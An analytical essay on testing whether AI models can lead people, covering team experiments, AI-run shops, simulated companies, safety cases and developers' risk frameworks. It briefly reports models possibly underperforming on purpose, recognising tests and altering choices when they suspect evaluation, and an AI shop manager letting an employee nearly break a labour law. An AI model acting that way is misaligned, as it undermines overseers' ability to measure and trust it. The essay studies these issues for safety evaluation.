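Six teams would be too few to score a model precisely. Team scores in the experiment have a standard deviation of about √(1 − 0.42) = 0.76 even after differences between leaders are removed, so with six teams the margin of error for one model is about 0.6 standard deviations. That is nearly as large as the difference between an average leader and a good one. With 40 teams, the margin falls to about 0.24. This requires 120 followers if each takes part once, which is feasible for an ordinary laboratory study.

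A model would have some unfair advantages, since it types faster than anyone and can reread every clue in an instant. The tester should first give it all the clues and see how well it solves the puzzles alone, then compare it with human leaders who solve them alone about as well. If no person matches it, the task should depend more on dealing with people. For example, the tester could pay some followers to keep a clue to themselves, so that the leader has to win them over.

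Followers' beliefs about their leader also matter. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025), teams of three heard that either an experienced human or a trained algorithm would pick their best player for a £0.50 bonus. As the title indicates, the manager's supposed gender affected how people saw both human and AI managers. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) used much the same game with only AI managers. With an ethics board's approval, a tester could tell only half of the teams that their leader is a model.

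Having the model lead AI followers would be cheaper, since Weidmann and colleagues spent $23 per participant with AI followers and $114 with human ones. But the .81 correlation comes from human leaders, so applying it to a model would repeat the mistake of assuming that a correlation found in people holds for models. A model might lead copies of itself very well because they write in the same way. Warm leadership also helped less with AI followers than with human ones. Similarly, in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), an experiment in which 2,234 people made advertisements, those who teamed up with an AI agent did worse when more of their messages to it were personal and better when more were about the task. A model could therefore succeed with AI followers by using a brisk style that human followers would not tolerate.

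Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which models led randomly assigned human teams. In the two studies of AI managers, the manager only handed out a bonus. In the advertising experiment, the AI was a teammate. Teams of humans and AI produced 50% more advertisements per worker than all-human teams, with better text but worse images.

*Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) comes somewhat closer. In each turn of a game, a model has to work out whether it or a player in the human role is better placed to act. It can make a move itself, guide the other player or defer to them. Qwen 3.8 27B made the move itself in every turn when it had the shorter route to the goal, and guided the other player in 97% of turns when that player's route was shorter. That is sensible delegation, though in real work the person best placed to act may be tired, busy or unwilling.

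### A shop and a café with model managers

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, put models in charge of employees in April 2026. An agent called Luna, built on Anthropic's Claude, runs a shop in San Francisco, and another, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Luna got a company credit card, internet access and a $100,000 budget to design and open the shop, choose the goods and hire staff. Fortune (2026) reports that the staff are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay.

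*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. 凤凰网's *全球首例AI老板炒员工真相* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Luna had given this employee repeated warnings and extra training, but had also said not to worry too much about being late. Months later, Andon Labs' staff told Luna to look up the policy and reconsider whether the employee should stay. Luna proposed a written warning and, after further prompting, dismissal. A co-founder of the company thought a human supervisor would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner.

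A situational judgment test would have missed this failure because the scenario would have stated both the lateness and the rule. Luna gave a defensible answer once the staff had pointed it to them, much as a test taker might. But for months it had not noticed the pattern or connected it with its own rules.

In the rest of the record, the agents seem to prefer pleasing people. 虎嗅网's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the two agents approved all 26 requests for leave and sent no formal warning for 27 late arrivals at Luna's shop. Mona offered one applicant more than they had asked for. Luna let an employee who was saving for a car work every day for a month, which would have broken a local law against working seven days in a row, and people at Andon Labs had to step in.

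凤凰网 attributes the leniency to limited memory, not empathy. Forgetting the handbook explains the missing penalties, but it can't explain another case that 虎嗅网 describes, in which Luna had the relevant facts and still chose the kind answer. An employee wanted the next day off for a friend's graduation, and Luna learned from the other staff that nobody could cover the shift. The employee then thought it would be better to come in after all, but Luna insisted on the day off, and the shop stayed closed.

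It is harder to say whether that was bad management. Losing a day's takings may be worth it to keep a loyal employee, and human managers approve most requests for leave too. The experiment has no comparable shops with human managers and covers only two businesses over a few months, and accounts of it rely largely on Andon Labs' own description. The company calls the dismissal a single event and admits that it had to remind Luna to act. The experiment is good evidence that a model can fail in ways that a written test doesn't cover, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

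### Simulated companies

Simulations can provide the repetition that real shops lack. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had 16 models run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. (*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* describes a different CEO-Bench, in which models weigh conflicting advice from simulated colleagues.) The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The model sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and negotiates with business customers, using 34 software tools and a database of 19 tables. Its score is the cash left at the end, and the run stops if the company goes bankrupt.

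The model can't see much of the information that matters. It has to infer the preferences of 26 customer groups, each with its own limits on price and quality, from sales, cancellations and posts on a simulated social network. Research takes weeks to produce benefits, customers' tastes drift, and competitors improve. Formulas decide nearly all the outcomes, so a model can't succeed through persuasion, which has worked in simulations where another model plays the suppliers.

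Every model had three runs at its highest reasoning setting. The table gives some of the results from the July 2026 version.

| Player | Final cash in best run | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, no language model | $15.8 million | Not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | None |
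| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $38,000 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Bankrupt | 3 of 3 |

Only the top three models in this table made money in any run. Nine others finished at least one run with less money than they started with, and four went bankrupt every time. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. Results also varied widely from run to run. GPT-5.6 Sol earned more than $10 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two.

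The simple rule beat every model. It keeps prices fixed, concentrates on a few groups of customers and buys computing capacity according to recent use. But the comparison favors the rule, because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of it in the simulation and report the best one, whereas each model had three attempts and could not learn from one to the next. The result mainly shows that a steady, sensible policy was available and that the models failed to find it or stick to it. No people played, so the result doesn't show whether a human manager would have found it.

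The results also depend on the software around the model. Chen and colleagues cleared each model's history every simulated week, except for a file of its own notes. When they instead ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the coding tools made by each model's developer, both did worse. Newer models have come out since July. Claude Fable 5 was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, whose best run ended with about $71,000, so the July figures probably understate what current models can do.

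YC-Bench, another simulated start-up, begins with $200,000 and eight employees and lasts a year. SuanNi's *How Top AI Models Survived a Year‑Long Virtual Startup Simulation* reports that three of the 12 models tested ended the year with a profit.

An older experiment, which Hamza Mudassir and colleagues reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 2024, did include people. In it, 344 students and bank executives ran a simulated car company. GPT-4o beat even the best of them on most measures, such as profit, but the game's virtual board dismissed it sooner because it coped badly with sudden shocks such as a collapse in demand. GPT-4o is long out of date, but its pattern of high profits followed by collapse resembles some of the CEO-Bench runs, and a test of separate scenarios would not reveal it.

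Like leading people, and unlike judgment tests, these simulations require the manager to notice problems, wait for the results of decisions, keep a plan going for months and live with earlier mistakes. The company in CEO-Bench, however, has customers and competitors but no staff, so nobody needs encouragement, holds a grudge or resigns because of an unfair rota. A model could make a fortune there and still be unbearable to work for, or go bankrupt because it forecasts cash badly and still be a considerate and effective team leader.

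### Judgment scores beside results

Nobody seems to have compared leadership judgment scores with simulation results for the same models, or with any other measure of how they manage. The closest thing to a comparison comes from Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which happen to have both taken the British exam in professional conduct for doctors and run the company in CEO-Bench. Gemini had the highest exam score of the six chatbots, at 71%, but went bankrupt by day 150 in all three of its CEO-Bench runs. Claude scored lower on the exam but survived the full 500 days in two of its three runs.

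Two models are too few to establish a correlation, and their exam scores did not differ significantly. The exam scores also came from the chatbots' free versions, while CEO-Bench used the models' highest settings. A proper study would use the same versions and settings throughout, a leadership test with new items, and human teams for the models to lead.

A tester with only one model can still check its answers against its behavior by comparing situations instead of models. For example, the tester could prepare 100 problems, each as both a test item and an exercise in which the model manages a team through messages and the problem comes up unannounced. Suppose the model picks the keyed answer on 80 of the items. If it handles 60 of those 80 problems well in the exercise but only 8 of the other 20, its answers help predict its conduct, because the gap between 75% and 40% is larger than the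 margin of error of about 24 percentage points. If it handles 36 of the 80 and 9 of the 20 well, both rates are 45%, and its answers don't help predict which problems it will handle well.

Where possible, graders should judge how well a model handled a problem by the outcome, such as whether the recruit in the Marta case got trained and whether Marta still trusts her manager. Reading everything the model did would take a lot of time. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the company could check nearly all of its vending machine agents' conversations with customers by hand, but not also their reasoning and tool use, so it had other models watch for clear misconduct. But models can grade generously, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the answers to conflicts with employees, so people should grade at least a sample.

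A third run of the exercise would also be useful, with a colleague who points out the problem and asks the model what it intends to do. A model that handles the problem well only then has the same weakness as Luna, and its manager could partly make up for this by reminding it weekly to check the attendance records. If a model still avoids the unpopular decision after being reminded, it needs a different remedy.

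## Using scores to argue that a model can or cannot lead people

An AI company could offer a model's poor leadership score as evidence that the model is safe to release. Some harmful plans depend on someone who can organise people, and those plans would probably fail if neither the model nor the person using it could do that.

### Safety cases and inability arguments

Engineers call a full argument of this kind a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm if its developer deploys it in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the argument to a given context. A safety case for a model used as a chatbot therefore doesn't cover the same model when it has access to a bank account and a phone line.

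Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds, and illustrate them with reasons a diamond might be safe from a robber. The robber may be an infant (inability), in jail (control) or honest (trustworthiness), or the head of the security service may vouch for the diamond's safety (deference). An argument based on a leadership score is an inability argument.

To make an inability argument, a red team (people who play the attacker) first lists plans by which the model or its users could cause a catastrophe. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the plans. The developer trains the model on examples of the tasks done well (fine-tuning) and shows that it still fails. The developer also has to argue that this training brings out whatever ability the model has, that the model won't gain the ability while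 in use, and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers.

Developers already argue partly in this way. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) accepts the risk from a model that reaches none of its capability levels, on the grounds that such a model should lack the abilities needed to cause severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that an early argument against sabotage by a developer's own models may "rely heavily on capability limitations". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats complete safety cases as a goal and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

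Arguments that a model is unable to do something get weaker as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on these arguments, but that later ones will have to explain why a capable model won't use its abilities to cause harm. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated research, and that the decision took more subjective judgment than the company would like.

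### What a low score supports

A leadership test makes a poor proxy task because people can fail it and still lead. If scores correlate at .3 with leadership performance, roughly three in ten supervisors with a very poor score would still lead better than average. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for models. A mediocre leader can also be good enough to finish a harmful project.

Other people can also supply the leadership a model lacks. An experienced organiser who asks a model for technical advice doesn't need it to lead anyone. Poor leadership skills therefore make a model safer only when nobody else involved can lead, such as when a lone user has no experience of managing people or the model is acting on its own.

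A low score may also understate what the model can do. Clymer and colleagues point out that it is easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because the right prompt sometimes greatly improves performance. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its own evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or having it produce several answers and keeping the best. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats what testers get out of a model in one round as a lower bound on its abilities.

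The answer key can lower a score too. Suppose American managers built the key, and it gives points for confronting a colleague openly about a mistake. A model whose answer is to go through a trusted third person would lose points, although that approach might work better with a team in another country.

Some models refuse to play the part and reply that they have no staff. Refusals are especially likely if the scenario involves a harmful project, so developers run some misuse tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had less of the training that makes it refuse. More advanced models might also deliberately do worse than they can.

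Clymer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning to uncover hidden abilities. If a model still fails new judgment-test items after training on hundreds of similar ones, its low score is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability. But if it now passes, it may only have learned the habits of test writers. Examples of good leaders working with their teams would be better training material than keyed answers.

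### What a high score supports

Choosing a response is only one part of leading. Suppose a model notices 60% of the problems in its team, picks a good response to 90% of those, and carries out 70% of its good choices properly. It then handles

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.38

or 38% of the problems well. A judgment test measures only the 90%. Even perfect choices would raise the result only to 42%.

A high score is better evidence that a model could advise a leader than that it could lead people itself. A manager who asks for advice has already noticed the problem, describes it much as a test scenario would, and carries out the advice. If the model also changes its answers correctly when the facts change, its score is some evidence that it could help an inexperienced person run a team. This matters for a safety case because that person's project might be harmful.

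The score may also reflect care that the model takes only during tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the auditors found signs that the model had taken the situation for a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how the choices changed. The audits did not test leadership, but a story about an office followed by four lettered options must be among the easiest tests to recognise.

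### When most models score near the top

Once most models score near the top of a test, the test no longer separates them. Evaluators call this saturation. Suppose one model would get 92% of all possible items right and another 98%, so the first makes four times as many mistakes. On a 20-item test, their expected scores are 18.4 and 19.6, a difference that chance could easily hide or reverse. A tester would need about 200 items for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if the models' mistakes are unrelated.

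Other kinds of evaluation have already saturated, including Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from such research as low, but less confidently than before.

Scores on a judgment test may level off below 100% because some of the keyed answers are debatable. If experts would defend a different answer on two of 20 items, a model with excellent judgment might score 90%, and one that scored 100% might have been exposed to the answer key. Harder items don't easily solve this, because a judgment item is often hard only when its two best options are close, and then experts disagree too.

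A saturated test can't be used to argue that a model is unable to lead people, because that argument needs failures. High scores don't prove that the model can lead people either. OpenAI's framework makes the same point about its own screening tests. Some of them can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't establish that it has.

### What a useful threshold would require

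A threshold for leadership ability has to be based on the least leadership that a particular plan needs. The claim that a model "can lead people" is too vague to test, but one could test whether it can keep four strangers working on a shared task for a month using only written messages.

The developer should also decide what score would count before seeing the result. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its newest model had not reached the higher of its two biology thresholds. In that evaluation, no report that people wrote with a model's help scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but Mowshowitz wanted to know what higher score would have meant the threshold was reached.

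The threshold also needs a safety margin. Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn it before a model reaches a dangerous level. A developer could do the same with the experiment in which leaders ran several randomly assigned teams. It might become concerned once human teams led by a model did as well as those of a poor human leader, about 0.65 standard deviations below the average team, and might set the alert threshold at 1.0 below. With 40 teams, the margin of error is about 0.24, so a model whose teams averaged 1.3 below would be under both levels even after allowing for error. A model whose teams averaged 0.9 below would have set off the alert, and the developer would have to investigate before claiming that the model can't lead.

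A written test could be a quick first screen if models below a certain score reliably failed the team exercise. Showing that they do would take a lot of evidence. If 20 low-scoring models all failed, the true share of such models that can lead a team could still be as high as 14%. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. A plan to cause a catastrophe needs more than leadership to succeed, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the rest of the safety case would still have to justify a probability far below 14%.

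Clymer and colleagues also recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case. For leadership, these experts could spend a few weeks trying to get the model to run a team well, using any prompts and software they chose.

### What developers measure

None of the three developers' frameworks has a threshold for leading or coordinating people.

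| Framework | Risk areas or thresholds | Closest to leading people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Influence operations |
| Google | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Harmful manipulation |
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned models in high-stakes settings; automated research | Doing the work of large research teams |

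The lists may change. Google says it keeps looking for further areas of severe risk. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework, which overlaps with the one in the table.

Harmful manipulation is about persuasion. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes Google's definition, which concerns models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. A leader also has to persuade people, but must decide who does what, notice who is falling behind, and keep the team's trust after an unpopular decision as well. A model could be very good at changing strangers' minds and bad at these other tasks. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and thinks that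 monitoring models in use may work better than testing them before release.

The closest test in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, is Anthropic's influence campaign evaluation. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a set of notes on the card that introduced the evaluation, explains that a helpful-only model must use the tools of a simulated social media platform to run a whole campaign despite moderators and opponents. The campaign in one of the two scenarios aims to discourage people from voting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model's helpful-only version did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1.

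This evaluation covers planning and persistence, which a situational judgment test leaves out. But it has the model influence an audience rather than manage a team whose members can quarrel, ask for help or quit. Neither the summary of that card nor Mowshowitz's list of topics from the later Mythos 5.2 card mentions a test of leadership. Summaries leave things out, so a developer may have run one without giving it much prominence.

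There is a reasonable case for leaving leadership off the list. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is whether a model could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists for a team that already has money and trained staff. People who can run a small team are far more common than such specialists, so a model that can do it adds less to the danger. This argument is weaker when the user is alone and nobody would follow them, or when the model acts on its own.

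### What to demand of a reported score

A reader should not accept a claim about a model's leadership without at least these six things:

1. **The test and its key.** What kind of judgment does the test measure, who built the key, and could the model have seen either?
2. **The instruction.** The exact wording, including whether it asked what one should do or what one would do, and whether the people got the same wording.
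3. **The runs.** How many there were, whether each started a fresh conversation, what order the options came in, and how the tester scored refusals.
4. **The norm group.** Who the people were, how much they had led, and when they took the test.
5. **The result without the scenarios.** How much of the score the model keeps when it sees only the options.
6. **A comparison with behaviour.** How the same version of the model did when it had to manage people, or at least a simulated team.

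Take an invented claim from a developer:

> Our new model scored 45% on a leadership test, below nearly 90% of managers. It could not organise people for a harmful project.

Suppose the developer answers a reader's questions about the test as follows. The test has 20 items, each with four options and one keyed answer. Twelve executives of an American retail chain wrote the key, and the norm group is 300 of the chain's managers, who averaged 60% with a standard deviation of 12 points. The managers were asked what they *should* do, but the model was asked what it *would* do and answered in a single run without reasoning first. It got nine items right. On five others it replied that it was an AI and had no employees, and the developer counted these as wrong.

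Without the five refusals, the model got nine of 15 items right, or 60%, which matches the managers' average. That figure is too high if the refused items were the hardest, and its margin of error is about 25 percentage points. But the model's place in the bottom tenth depends entirely on how the developer scored the refusals. The developer should repeat the test with the managers' wording, time to reason, the options in several orders, and a helpful-only version of the model.

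The developer never removed the scenarios, so nobody knows how much the score depended on them. The developer also didn't compare the score with behaviour, which the second sentence of the claim requires. If human teams led by the model did about as well as those led by average leaders, the claim would be false whatever the test score. If they clearly did worse than a poor leader's teams, even with the best prompts that outsiders could find, the developer would have a real argument, based on the teams' results rather than the test.

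For now, the developer can say only that in one run the model declined to answer five items and agreed with a retail chain's executives on nine of the other 15.
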